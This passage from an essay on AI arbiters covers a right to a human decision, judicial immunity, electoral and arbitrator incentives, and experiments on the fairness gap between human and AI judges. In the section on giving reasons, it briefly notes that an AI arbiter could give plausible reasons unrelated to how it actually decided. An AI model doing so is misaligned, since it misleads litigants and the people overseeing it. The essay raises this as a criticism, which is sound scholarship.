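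Susienka can reply that the hurried judge neglects a duty she could fulfil tomorrow. A tenant can appeal to her conscience or shame her into looking up from the file. But the mere possibility of respect may be worth little to someone who doesn't receive it. Being ignored by a person who ought to care may even be more insulting than a ruling from a machine that nobody expected to care.

Some of the fault lies with whoever gave the judge 60 cases. A state that wants its judges to bear moral weight has to pay for the time that takes, and AI could help free up some of it. Suppose the tenants in 50 of the cases do not dispute what they owe, and an AI system handles those. The judge then has 18 minutes for each of the other ten, which allows something closer to a real hearing, though the 50 lose their brief appearance before a human being. A tenant who admits the debt is still losing her home,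 so on Susienka's view she has as strong a claim to be seen as the others.

Susienka allows that AI may sometimes be the best option overall despite this loss, and that people who have suffered biased treatment from human courts may prefer it. But she doubts that having a person approve the AI's output would be enough, because that person would be under pressure to agree and would be more removed from the people affected.

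### A right to a human decision

Susienka therefore supports a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases. This right could take the form of a ban on certain automated decisions, a chance to opt out of them, or an appeal to a human afterwards. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation already lets people refuse decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects on them, though the regulation does not cover criminal investigations. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin held that a court may not use a computer-generated risk score as the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community.

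Susienka cites both Tasioulas and the law professor Aziz Huq as advocates of the right. In an argument that supports it, Tasioulas compares a cancer diagnosis, where patients may care only about accuracy, with a criminal sentence. A robot judge might be less biased and more consistent than a human one, but he thinks using one would sacrifice the reciprocity among fellow citizens that is central to the rule of law. He also thinks it would not share in human solidarity, and its reasoning might be so unlike a person's that it could not give a defendant reasons he could understand for imprisoning him. The last point has weakened since 2022, because language models now write reasons that people can follow, though these may not be the reasons behind the decision.

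In *A Right to a Human Decision*, however, Huq (2020) argues that none of four possible grounds justifies such a right in general: accuracy across the population, a person's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the lack of individual consideration, and harmful effects on society. He would replace it with a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a tool is well calibrated if, for example, about 30 of every 100 people it rates at a 30 per cent risk of reoffending go on to reoffend. Huq's right would also cover due process, privacy and equality.

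Two of Huq's examples show why the choice is hard. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was denied federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. After residents objected, Flint, Michigan, gave up a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. The people who took over its job found far fewer. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* sums up Huq's position as a preference for "better machines rather than their substitution with humans".

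A human appeal can also add errors. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* describes a hypothetical case in which an automated system correctly gives some students low grades, and mainly wealthy parents complain. If the people who hear the complaints are too easily persuaded, they will raise correct grades and increase the total number of errors.

Huq is closer to Tasioulas than this suggests. He would not let machines make decisions that involve "ethical or otherwise morally charged judgments". He also thought machines suited only large numbers of similar decisions with plenty of past data, which excluded many matters that courts now settle at trial. That technical limit looks dated, since a language model can draft a ruling on a dispute unlike any before it, but his moral limit does not depend on what machines can do.

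Huq and Tasioulas still disagree about bail and sentencing. Huq considers the predictive judgments in both suitable for machines. Tasioulas objects to treating bail as mainly a prediction of whether the accused will flee or reoffend, because a judge should also consider how serious the charge is and how detention would affect the accused's dependants. Solove and Matsumi (2024) similarly warn that automated decisions rely too much on what can be counted, which changes the nature of the decision. A tool might predict perfectly whether a mother of three will flee, but that wouldn't settle whether she should spend six months in jail awaiting trial.

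A right to a human decision is also harder to apply to a dispute than to a criminal sentence, because a dispute has two sides. Susienka would let people have an AI judge if they want one. But suppose the builder asks for an AI system because, in his experience, the local judges favour people like the homeowner, while she insists on a human being. Upholding her right would force him to accept the kind of arbiter he has reason to fear. Granting his request would mean that she has no right to a human decision, since she could get one only if her opponent agreed.

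## Whether human judges bear consequences, and whether that improves their rulings

Human judges usually face only weak penalties for ruling badly, so studying their rulings can help test whether an arbiter needs something to lose. Some judges and arbitrators face stronger pressure, from voters or from the parties who choose them, and researchers have measured how that pressure changes their rulings.

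### Immunity from lawsuits

In July 1971, Ora McFarlin asked Harold Stump, a judge in DeKalb County, Indiana, to approve the sterilisation of her 15-year-old daughter, Linda. In her petition, McFarlin described Linda as "somewhat retarded" and complained that she had stayed out overnight with young men. Yet Linda attended public school and had moved up with her class each year. Stump signed the petition the same day without holding a hearing, notifying Linda or appointing anyone to represent her. A few days later, she entered hospital believing she was having her appendix out. About two years later, when she had married and could not become pregnant, she learned that a surgeon had sterilised her.

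Linda Sparkman sued Judge Stump, and in *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978) the U.S. Supreme Court ruled by five votes to three that he was immune. The majority relied on *Bradley v. Fisher* (1872), in which a disbarred lawyer had sued a judge and the Court held that a judge must be free to act on his own convictions, "without apprehension of personal consequences to himself". Immunity covers mistakes, malice and even acts beyond the judge's powers. A judge loses it only if the act was not judicial or the court clearly had no jurisdiction over the subject. For example, a probate judge who tried a criminal case could be liable, but a criminal judge who convicted someone of a crime that did not exist would be immune.

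In *Pierson v. Ray* (1967), the Court had applied the same immunity to civil rights suits. It reasoned that losing parties would otherwise hound judges with accusations of malice or corruption, which would intimidate them without making their decisions more principled. Federal courts apply the rule routinely. The Ninth Circuit (2026), for example, applied it in refusing to revive a suit that Carl Gordon had brought without a lawyer against judges over one of his earlier cases.

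Justice Powell's dissent in *Stump* explains what makes judicial immunity tolerable. Some people lose valid claims so that everyone can have independent judges, and *Bradley* justified that sacrifice on the ground that they had other remedies, such as an appeal. Linda had none, because Stump's secrecy kept her from knowing there was anything to appeal. On Powell's reasoning, judges can be immune from suit as long as someone else can correct their rulings. A defender of AI arbiters could make the same argument, but would have to show that the correction works.

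The federal ruling that protected a judge accused of leaving a decision to AI arose from a divorce case in Nevada. T. Matthew Phillips, a lawyer representing himself, filed five motions that Judge Mari Parlade denied together as frivolous because they lacked a heading the local rules required. According to Yona's *No Can Sue*, Phillips said he had included the heading, though not in capital letters. He took this as proof that an AI system had reviewed his motions and that Parlade had not checked its work. He sued her in federal court, arguing that a judge who had done no thinking had not performed a judicial act.

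Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed *Phillips v. Parlade* in August 2026. She held that issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function and that the dispute arose from a case before Parlade, so immunity applied even if Phillips's allegations were true. She did not decide whether Parlade had used AI. A missed heading is weak evidence of AI use, since a hurried clerk could have made the same mistake.

The decision follows the precedents but fits their rationale less well. The Court protected judges so that they could act on their own convictions, and a judge who signed a machine's ruling without reading it would not be acting on any. Still, an exception for AI would encourage losing parties to allege that a machine had decided their cases, and judges would then have to testify about how they reached their decisions. Volokh pointed out in Reason that a litigant can still raise the complaint on appeal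 or in state disciplinary proceedings. But if Phillips's account is right, neither the system that decided his motions nor the judge who issued the ruling would be liable to him.

### What a judge can still lose

Federal judges in the United States also have secure jobs and salaries. They hold office "during good Behaviour", which in practice usually means for life, and Congress cannot cut their pay. Alexander Hamilton defended both rules in *The Federalist*, a series of essays supporting the proposed Constitution. In No. 78 (1788) he argued that judges with temporary appointments would try to please whoever could renew them. They would defer to the president or Congress if either held that power, and care too much about popularity if the people held it. He added that few able lawyers would give up a lucrative practice for a temporary post. In No. 79 he defended the rule on pay on the ground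 that "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will".

The rule against judging one's own cause removes a judge's financial interest in who wins. Hamilton went further and wanted to protect judges from people who might penalise them for their rulings. He still thought Congress should be able to impeach judges for misconduct, but it seldom does. In the 230 years after 1789, the House of Representatives impeached 15 federal judges and the Senate removed eight, none of them for an honest mistake of law. Judges can also go to prison for crimes, as Ciavarella did, because immunity from damages does not extend to prosecution.

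Reversal is a more ordinary risk, although appellants in the United States win fewer than one case in ten. Davidson, Lera and Mahari (2026), in *The Determinants of Judicial Promotion*, followed 2,588 federal trial judges from 1930 onwards and found that those with more reversals were less likely to be promoted to an appeals court. But only 232 of the judges were promoted, and politics mattered more than performance. In any given year, a judge's odds of promotion were about eight times as high if the president belonged to the same party as the president who first appointed the judge.

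Promotion is supposed to recognise good work, but the hope of it can also bias rulings by giving judges a stake in the outcome. Davidson and colleagues cite earlier research on appeal judges with a realistic chance of reaching the Supreme Court. While a seat there was vacant, these judges ruled more often for the federal government, whose president would choose the new justice. Judges with no such prospects did not change how they ruled.

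Reversals can change how judges decide even if they carry no penalty. Norway assigns appeals to panels by chance, and some panels reverse more sentences than others, so some trial judges are reversed more often by chance. Bhuller and Sigstad (2025) used this randomness in *Feedback and Learning* and found that having a sentence reversed changed how likely judges were to impose prison in later cases. The judges may have been learning from the correction or protecting their reputations. Either way, their later sentences were closer to what appeal judges wanted only if they understood the correction correctly, and even then the sentences were not necessarily more just.

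Appeal judges have political leanings too. Cohen and Dehejia found that reversals in American courts depend partly on which party's president nominated the trial judge and the appeal judges, especially in ideological cases. A trial judge who tried to avoid every reversal might follow the politics of the appeals court as well as the law.

### Sentences before an election

Many American states let voters remove judges, so researchers can test Hamilton's fear that judges would court popularity. *Judge AI*, a study of language models as judges, notes that research has identified many non-legal influences on judges but made little progress in measuring their strength. Studies of judicial elections are among the more informative, because they can compare how the same judge decides similar cases at different times before the next election.

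Huber and Gordon (2004), in *Accountability and Coercion*, examined 22,095 sentences for aggravated assault, rape and robbery in Pennsylvania in the 1990s. After their first election, trial judges there face voters every ten years in a yes-or-no retention vote with no opponent. One would expect elections to influence judges least under such a system. Huber and Gordon measured how far each judge was into the ten-year term and accounted for the sentencing guidelines, the defendant's characteristics and whether the defendant pleaded guilty.

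Judges about to face the voters imposed sentences roughly 2.9 to 4.3 months longer than they would have in similar cases at the start of their terms. The lower figure comes from the strictest analysis, which compares judges only with themselves. The increase was 24 to 37 per cent of the median sentence, which was about 12 months. Across all the cases, Huber and Gordon attribute at least 1,818 to 2,705 years of additional prison time to approaching elections.

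They explain the pattern by what voters are likely to hear. Most voters know almost nothing about a judge's work, so a single notorious case can turn them against her. If she releases someone early and he commits another crime, his victims and the police can publicise her mistake. If she keeps someone in prison for an extra year, he may complain, but nearly all prisoners say their sentences are too long. Judges therefore have more to fear from leniency, just as the arbitrator in the earlier example had more to fear from the side with a lawyer.

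*Judicial Decision Making* (Cohen, Klement and Neeman, 2015), a later study using data from the same state's sentencing commission, found evidence that judges with a harsh record became more lenient before elections, while lenient judges became harsher. In its model, judges do this to correct the reputation their past sentences gave them. If that is right, electoral pressure does not make every judge more severe. But a defendant's sentence would still depend on the judge's reputation and how close the election is, which have nothing to do with the crime.

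Berdejó and Yuchtman (2013), in *Crime, punishment, and politics*, found a similar cycle in Washington State, where judges stand for election every four years and can face opponents. Their main analysis covered 18,447 sentences for murder, rape, robbery and assault. At the end of a judge's cycle, sentences were about 6.8 months longer than at the beginning, or roughly 10 per cent of the average sentence, and judges were about 50 per cent more likely to exceed the recommended range.

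Berdejó and Yuchtman checked whether the increase had some other cause, such as worse crimes or tougher prosecutors in election years. Sentences did not rise among judges who were about to retire and had no election to worry about. Nor did they rise for less serious crimes, which attract less publicity. Neighbouring Oregon, where judges have a different election calendar, did not follow Washington's pattern. Judges responded to the threat of a challenger even though it was small. They filed for re-election 456 times in the period but faced a primary challenger only 39 times.

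Elections have this effect only in some states. Dippel and Poyker (2019), in *How Common are Electoral Cycles in Criminal Sentencing?*, applied the same method to ten states and found clear cycles only in Pennsylvania, Washington and North Carolina, the three that earlier researchers had already studied. The data ruled out cycles in Georgia, Kentucky and Minnesota, and were inconclusive in Alabama, Colorado and Tennessee. In Virginia, where the legislature appoints judges, sentencing did not change significantly before reappointment. Dippel and Poyker think cycles appear where elections are competitive, but ten states are a small sample for testing this. Kentucky's judges had far fewer campaign donors than Washington's but faced challengers about as often.

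Voters can also influence judges who are not on the ballot. In 2016 Judge Aaron Persky of Santa Clara County, California, sentenced Brock Turner, a Stanford student convicted of sexual assault, to six months in jail. He had followed the probation department's recommendation, according to The Royal Gazette's *Everyone loses when California recalls an elected judge*. Voters removed him in 2018, in the state's first judicial recall since 1932. *Incentive Effects of Recall Elections* (2022) used records from six Californian counties and found that sentences suddenly became much harsher when the campaign began. According to *A Silent Corrupting Force?*, an earlier version of the study, other judges gave harsher sentences, and the change followed the announcement of the campaign rather than the vote. The extra punishment may have fallen disproportionately on minority defendants.

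The studies measure the length of sentences without an independent standard for which are correct, so they cannot rule out that judges are too lenient for most of their terms and get it right only when an election is near. If voters want longer sentences, one could defend the increase as democratic. But similar crimes should not bring different sentences depending on how close an election is. What the public wants also depends on what people know. Huber and Gordon describe an experiment in which almost everyone who read a newspaper account of a case wanted a harsher sentence, while far fewer of those who read a fuller account of the court proceedings thought the sentence too lenient. Elections may therefore make judges answer to opinions that voters would abandon if they had sat through the trial.

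### Arbitrators who need to be chosen again

Private arbitrators often depend on the parties for their next fee. *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2025) studied about 5,000 disputes between American consumers and financial advisers from 1998 to 2019. The industry's regulator gives both sides a random list of possible arbitrators, and each side can strike some names. Only the arbitrators selected for the case are paid.

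Industry-friendly arbitrators on the lists were 50 per cent more likely to be selected than consumer-friendly ones. Brokerage firms reportedly keep private rankings of arbitrators, while a consumer with one dispute has no reason to compile any. If both sides knew the arbitrators equally well, each would strike out those who tended to favour the other, and an arbitrator would gain nothing by leaning either way. The firms' advantage shrank when the consumer hired a lawyer who specialised in arbitration.

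The choice of arbitrator considerably affects the award. An arbitrator one standard deviation more industry-friendly awarded consumers 14 percentage points less of the sum they claimed. In a median case, with $240,000 in dispute, that cost the consumer $33,600.

Firms might just be choosing arbitrators who already agreed with them. To find out how much arbitrators also adjust their rulings to get work, Egan and colleagues built a model in which arbitrators weigh their fees against their own view of a fair award. In the model, consumers would receive $60,000 more on average if neither side had a say in choosing the arbitrator. About 40 per cent of that difference comes from arbitrators competing to seem acceptable to firms. Even a well-informed consumer could not escape this part of the bias, because everyone on the list would lean towards firms. Doubling arbitrators' pay would lower the average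 award by a further $45,000, since they would have more to lose by displeasing firms.

These dollar figures rest on assumptions about what arbitrators privately consider fair, which nobody can observe directly, but the 50 per cent difference in selection does not. Both results suggest that the prospect of future work makes arbitrators less fair when only one side knows their record. When both sides are well informed, as unions and employers usually are, the same incentive can make arbitrators fairer, because either side can strike out anyone who favours the other too much. The telephone company's customers in the earlier example would be worse off than these investors, since they could not strike out anyone.

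### Answering for the reasoning or for the result

The voters and firms in these studies could penalise an arbiter for a result without asking how she had reached it. Voters removed Persky, for example, because they objected to a sentence he had imposed, even though California's judicial disciplinary commission had examined complaints about it and found no grounds for discipline.

Suppose a judge has to sentence ten offenders, each with a one-in-ten chance of committing a violent crime if he gets a short term. If all ten get short terms, one will probably commit such a crime, and if she has to answer for results, she may lose her job over it. Long terms for all ten are safer for her, because nobody will notice the nine who spend extra years in prison without making anyone safer. If she has to answer for her reasoning instead, she can explain why a one-in-ten risk didn't justify long terms.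 A reviewer could still fault her for overlooking a previous conviction or misreading an expert's report, but she could avoid that criticism by taking more care.

An appeal comes closer to this second kind of review, but defendants in most states can challenge a sentence only on narrow legal grounds. An appeal would not usually have corrected a Pennsylvania sentence that was three months longer because of an election, since the judge could give respectable reasons for it. Some biases would escape correction in the same way. When Huber and Gordon compared sentences by the same judges, they found that nonwhite defendants received about 2.7 months more than white defendants in similar cases. This difference was visible in the results of thousands of cases but would not be visible in the reasons given for any one sentence. Results are therefore worth reviewing in large numbers, where one notorious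 crime has very little effect.

None of the studies compares judges who face some review with judges who answer to nobody. Washington's retiring judges had no election ahead of them, but they still had to justify unusual sentences, and an appeals court could reverse them. Their steadier sentencing is evidence that judges can do without electoral pressure when these other checks exist, but it doesn't show that they could do without the checks. It also doesn't refute Taleb and Sandis, who want decision-makers to share the harm they cause. Elections expose judges to blame instead, which may follow a good decision and may never follow a bad one.

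Replacing elected judges with an AI system might concentrate electoral pressure instead of removing it. An elected official who could adjust how severely the system punished robbery might lengthen every robber's sentence in the state at once as an election approached. The Pennsylvania judges were at different points in their terms, so they never all faced the same pressure at the same time.

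## What experiments show about public acceptance of AI judges

Although most judges face few personal consequences for their decisions, people tend to rate a human judge's decision as fairer than the same decision from an AI system. Researchers call this difference the human-AI fairness gap. They usually measure it by asking people to read a story about a legal dispute and rate the fairness of the decision, changing only whether a human or an AI makes it.

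In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) report an experiment they ran in September 2020 with 1,710 people who matched the American population in age, gender, race and politics. Each person read one story about a 25-year-old named John Smith. In one version, an online shop refuses to refund $2,500 for a camera that John thinks has a smudged lens, and the dispute goes to arbitration. In another, he asks for bail after the police find four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third, he awaits sentencing for manslaughter because he waved a gun during a bank robbery and the teller died of a heart attack. John loses in every version, getting no refund, no bail or the maximum sentence of 15 years.

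Participants read stories that varied at random in whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing and whether anyone could follow the reasoning. Every story described the arbiter as highly competent. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7, and those who had read about an algorithm gave ratings 0.47 points lower on average. When Chen and colleagues repeated the bail story with 5,086 people in March 2021, the gap was 0.58 points. This difference is modest. If we paired a random person who read about the judge with a random person who read about the algorithm, the first would have given the higher rating about 59% of the time, counting ties as half.

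The average ratings in the first experiment depended more on the dispute than on the arbiter:

| Dispute | Human | Algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera refund | 3.6 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Bail | 4.6 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| Sentence for manslaughter | 5.0 | 4.4 | 0.6 |

Participants thought an algorithm that sentenced John to 15 years in prison for robbery was fairer than a human arbitrator who refused him a refund for a camera. They may have sided with John about the camera but not about the robbery, in which case their ratings of the procedure partly reflect their opinion of the result.

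Susienka and Tasioulas would expect people to care most about having a human judge when someone may go to prison. The gap is widest for sentencing, but chance could easily have produced the difference. The experiment was too small to settle the matter, since its results are compatible with a sentencing gap from about 0.65 points wider than the camera gap to 0.25 points narrower.

### What people think a machine lacks

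Chen and colleagues also asked participants how often they thought the arbiter was right, whether it had considered all the relevant facts, whether it had understood John's perspective and whether John would feel he had been able to make his case. They estimated that beliefs about accuracy explained 29 per cent of the gap, beliefs about thoroughness 27 per cent, beliefs about understanding 12 per cent and beliefs about John being able to make his case only 2 per cent. People seem to object to an AI judge mainly because they expect it to make more mistakes, even after reading that it is very accurate.

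These percentages are less certain than the gap itself because the experiment could randomly assign arbiters but not beliefs. Someone who dislikes the idea of a robot judge for another reason may also rate it as less accurate. Chen and colleagues call the assumption behind their estimates strong and acknowledge that they cannot verify it.

A hearing raised fairness ratings by about 0.3 points, and so did reasoning that people could follow. Each raised the algorithm's ratings about as much as the human judge's. The effect of the hearing is surprising, because the party before the algorithm spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. In the larger experiment, an algorithm that held a hearing was still rated less fair (4.3) than a human judge who held none (4.6). An algorithm that provided both a hearing and clear reasoning was rated about as fair as a human judge who provided neither.

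Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". People would still prefer a human judge who offered the same hearing and clarity, but many courts lack the resources to give everyone a proper hearing. If an AI system can provide one, a defendant's real choice may be between that hearing and a judge who reads the file in three minutes.

Giving specific reasons for a decision can narrow the gap in perceived fairness between human and automated decisions. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, presented 4,250 Germans with decisions by public authorities on three requests, none of them a court case. An Afghan asylum seeker wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother wanted a place at a bilingual daycare centre, and a student wanted to join a master's course. The decision letter either carried a human official's signature or stated that the decision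 was entirely automated.

Some letters gave no reason, while others mentioned only the "applicable regulations" or listed general criteria. The most informative letters either gave the cause, such as the mother's chosen centres being full, or explained what would have changed the result, such as choosing centres further away. The gap between automated and signed letters was more than 0.47 points on a seven-point scale when they gave no specific reasons, and about 0.2 points when they did. An automated letter that gave the cause scored roughly 0.6 points higher than a signed letter that gave no reason.

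The results also show that an authority can increase acceptance without explaining its decision. A reference to the applicable regulations raised ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points, even though it didn't tell the mother why she was refused. For the university place, people rated a signed letter with this reference about as fair as one with specific reasons. Participants also had no way to tell whether a specific reason was the real one. An arbiter like Arbitrus.ai, which uses one model to choose the winner and another to write the opinion, could therefore gain acceptance by giving reasons that had nothing to do with its decision.

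### A human who barely looks

Courts could also have a person review the algorithm's recommendations. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues tested this in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (2026), which reports two experiments with 7,651 participants, again using sentencing, bail and arbitration. Participants read about a human arbiter, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and made the final decision. Even minimal human review eliminated the fairness gap overall.

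Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, found much the same in a smaller experiment with 264 people, who rated joint human-AI decisions about as fair as decisions by a human alone. But earlier work by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach on policing, school admissions and refugee placement suggested that the amount of human involvement matters. People thought fully automated decisions the least fair and preferred a combination with a lot of human involvement, according to the summary in Barysė and Sarel's *Algorithms in the court* (2023). Whether people care how closely a judge checks a machine may therefore depend on the kind of decision or on how researchers describe the checking.

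The design of the experiments may partly explain this. According to a summary of an early version of the 2026 study, published by the Amsterdam Center for Law and Economics (ACLE, 2025), each participant read about only one court, so people who read about a brief review had no thorough one to compare it with. Someone choosing between the two for her own trial would probably prefer the thorough review.

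Even so, the result should worry litigants. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight could lead people to accept a flawed algorithm. A court could gain this acceptance by having someone glance at each draft and sign it, even if that person couldn't catch the system's errors. If T. Matthew Phillips was right that a Nevada judge had left his motions to an AI system, her signature may have made the rulings look fairer to outsiders without making them better.

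People seem to care which part of the work a machine does. Barysė and Sarel asked 296 people how much automation would produce the fairest result at each stage of a case. Participants favoured a moderate amount for gathering information, but less for analysing it, choosing the outcome and carrying out the decision. At the last stage, those in legal professions wanted less automation than others. This fits poorly with the idea that a judge's signature is enough, since a judge who only signs leaves the analysis and the choice of outcome to the machine.

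### Distrust of human judges

In the 2026 experiments, adding a human reviewer closed the gap completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. In the early version of the study, the gap was also smaller among Black participants than among white participants before a reviewer was added. Adding a person should reassure people less if they have less confidence in human judges, which may explain both results.

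In *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025) had 1,800 Americans read about judges who set bail or passed sentence with varying amounts of help from AI. Participants generally considered judges who relied on their own expertise more legitimate. But Black participants trusted AI-assisted decisions more, and thought them fairer, than white or Hispanic participants did. The researchers also cite a Pew survey in which 84 per cent of Black adults said that courts and police treat Black people less fairly than white people.

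This finding and the one about Black liberals can both be true because the two studies make different comparisons. Fine and colleagues compare how different groups see the same AI-assisted judge. The 2026 experiments also compare how one group sees different kinds of court. Black participants can think better of AI-assisted judges than white participants do and still prefer a judge who uses no AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of opinion research, describes another American study, by Kim and Peng, in which people generally preferred human judges but members of racial and ethnic minorities were more willing to approve of AI ones.

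Distrust of a particular person's discretion may also explain how rule-breakers behaved in an experiment with real money. In *Judged by Robots* (Locci and Massoni, 2025), four players each received 200 points and could put them into a project that benefited the group. Anyone who contributed less than the full amount faced a penalty and could choose whether a computer or a fifth person, the observer, would impose it. One version had two penalty scales, so a player who contributed 100 points would lose either 95 or 150. The computer picked a scale at random, while the observer could choose.

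Players who had broken the rule badly tended to prefer the computer when the size of the penalty was uncertain. They may have feared that a person would be angry with them, while the computer offered an even chance of the lighter penalty. But when the observer chose the lighter penalty, players rated it fairer than the same penalty from the computer. Otherwise they rated the two about equally. A computer that picks a light penalty by chance has not shown leniency, and people appear to value leniency when they get it. This gives some support to Brennan-Marquez's view that mercy is more than a lighter sentence. However, the players had chosen who would punish them, so those who rated the observer may have differed from those who rated the computer.

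### Quarrels between people who know each other

In John Smith's three cases, the size of the gap did not clearly depend on the kind of dispute, but Fujita and Watamura (2026), in *Psychological features of dispute content and public acceptance of AI*, found that it matters a good deal to acceptance. They asked 1,384 people in Japan how acceptable AI would be in 46 legal disputes, and confirmed the overall pattern with another 596. The answers fell into two groups. People strongly preferred a human for disputes about personal relationships. They were more open to AI in disputes about institutions and procedures, though even there they usually preferred a human.

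The two studies can both be right, because none of John's disputes involves anyone he knows. One is with a retailer and the others are with the state. A quarrel between siblings over their mother's care might have produced a wider gap. In Japan, what people expected of AI also accounted for about a quarter of the variation in how acceptable they found it.

Another Japanese study found no preference for the human judge. Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025), in *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, asked 1,735 people to imagine sitting on a murder trial. A judge recommended prison and an AI system recommended a suspended sentence, or the other way round. In one version, the defendant had strangled her husband, who regularly beat her. Participants gave the two opinions equal weight in that case, although Watamura and colleagues had expected them to follow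 the judge because it seems to call for human understanding. A second experiment with 1,731 people, about a man who had killed his terminally ill mother, produced the same result.

These mock jurors made the final decision themselves, so they could consider advice from the AI system without giving it any authority. The result doesn't contradict the fairness gap, but it suggests that people object less to a machine's advice than to a machine making the final decision. Watamura and colleagues also describe a Dutch experiment whose 958 participants considered automated decisions more useful than those of human experts in important judicial matters, so the preference for human decision-makers is not universal.

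Judges themselves are wary of AI in sentencing, bail and parole decisions. *Judging AI*, a survey experiment with 317 American judges, found that they trusted it less for these decisions than for research and education. They became somewhat more willing to adopt AI after reading a description of it as enhancing their role. Judges know more than the public about what judging involves, but they also have a professional interest in whether machines should pass sentence.

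There is much less evidence about mediation. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 488 Germans about AI for legal advice and "legal mediation", but it uses the second term for a system that takes a judge's place and proposes a solution, which may or may not be binding. Someone might let a machine suggest a settlement but refuse to let it impose one, so a study needs to ask about the two separately.

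### The missing experiment

None of these experiments set out to vary the consequences the arbiter faced. In the bail story, John's judge is "very experienced", but participants were not told whether anyone could discipline her for a careless decision or whether she lived under the same drug laws as John. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether people would find an arbiter fairer if it faced a performance sanction or reciprocal exposure.

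The existing results fit several explanations. People may expect an algorithm to be less accurate and thorough because it has nothing to lose, or because their own computers often go wrong. The finding that brief review by a judge is enough suggests that people don't require moral burden, since a judge who glances at a recommendation hardly feels its weight. They may instead want a decision-maker who can be disciplined or put on trial, as that judge still can. However, Watamura and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people trusted a robot judge as much as a human one when the robot appeared to feel empathy for the defendant, even though it had no more to lose than any other machine.

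Locci and Massoni's game included a human observer who imposed penalties but had little at stake. He never contributed to the project, so he could never receive those penalties himself, and the instructions mentioned no punishment for treating a player unfairly. Players rated his penalties about as fair as the computer's, except when he was lenient. We would expect this result if people prefer human judges because judges are subject to the same law. But it is only a hint, because a game about small sums differs from a court in so many other ways.

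A simple first test would be to tell half of the participants who read about a human judge that John cannot sue her, that her salary is safe and that judges rarely face discipline for their rulings. If her fairness rating fell towards the algorithm's, people had probably rated her higher because they mistakenly thought she had something to lose by ruling badly.

A fuller experiment would use eight versions of the bail story, combining three differences:

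- The arbiter is a human or an AI system.
- A careless decision costs the judge a month's pay, or costs the company behind the AI system $20,000, or else it costs nobody anything.
- The judge, or the company's directors, could one day face the same court, or else a treaty protects them from prosecution.

Every version of the experiment would give the arbiter the same error rate on past cases, and the penalty would be the same whichever side won. Participants would rate fairness and then estimate the arbiter's accuracy, to show whether a penalty matters in itself or only because people think it makes an arbiter careful. If stakes explain the fairness gap between human judges and AI systems, a judge with nothing to lose should score about as low as an AI system whose makers have nothing to lose. If people simply prefer humans, the gap should be the same in every version. Penalizing the directors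 is an imperfect substitute for penalizing the system, but no better one is available while courts do not put AI systems on trial.

The experiment would have to be large. With about 5,000 participants, as in the second experiment by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, researchers would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect of a penalty that shrank the gap by 0.28 points, or about half. To detect a reduction half that size, they would need about 20,000. Participants would also have to notice the penalty, and in the John Smith experiments about one in five could not correctly recall whether he had had a hearing.

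### Reading about a loss

Someone who spends a few minutes reading that John must stay in jail has nothing at stake. John would know whether he had planned to flee, whether the judge had overlooked something and what would happen to his family without his wages. He might care more than an onlooker about being heard, or he might care only about getting out. Voice accounted for just 2 per cent of the gap, but that figure comes from people who had nothing to say to the judge, so it may be a poor guide to what defendants want.

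Rating a judge as fair is also different from obeying the judge's ruling. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia cite research showing that people obey the law partly because they think it fair, and worry that AI judges could reduce compliance. But none of their participants had a ruling to obey, and it is unknown whether a half-point gap in fairness ratings would make a tenant less likely to pay what she owed. Locci and Massoni's players did have money at risk, but 200 points were worth only €7.40, and just one of the 20 rounds counted towards their pay.

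Attitudes may also have changed. Participants in 2020 and 2021 answered before ChatGPT existed, and many had probably never talked to a machine that could discuss a legal problem. Experience with AI was the strongest predictor of judges' attitudes in *Judging AI*, though judges who already liked AI may have been more likely to try it. The gap still appears in the studies published in 2026, so familiarity has not removed it so far.

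An arbitration service could learn more from real disputes. If both parties agreed to accept either a human or an AI arbiter, the service could assign one at random and record how many losing parties paid on time, complained or appealed. The people who agreed would be unusually open to AI, but they would have a real stake in the outcome.

### Acceptance without good grounds

Better experiments would still measure only whether people see an arbiter as legitimate, and people in Judge Ciavarella's courtroom saw him that way while he was taking kickbacks. Acceptance is better evidence of a right to decide when it depends on things that could justify an arbiter's power. Lazar counts a hearing and specific, truthful reasons as part of a fair procedure, and people more readily accept decisions that come with them. But an empty reference to regulations or a reviewer who hardly reads the file also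 increases acceptance, so an authority that knew this could win acceptance for a bad system without improving it.

Low acceptance doesn't prove that an arbiter lacks the right to decide, either. *Robophobia*, a law review article, argues that human bias against non-human decision-makers harms people. For example, it would be a mistake to reject self-driving cars merely because one had caused a fatal accident. If an AI system convicted fewer innocent defendants than juries do, a lower fairness rating from onlookers would be a weak reason to deny those defendants the option of using it.

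Public opinion can still matter to normative legitimacy in another way. Lazar thinks power needs authorisation from the people subject to it, so an AI court would lack that authorisation if citizens who understood how it worked voted against it. But the participants in these experiments only rated a fictional court after reading a page or so about it, and most had no way of knowing whether its rulings were any good.

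## Moral disagreements, where no agreed answer can be checked

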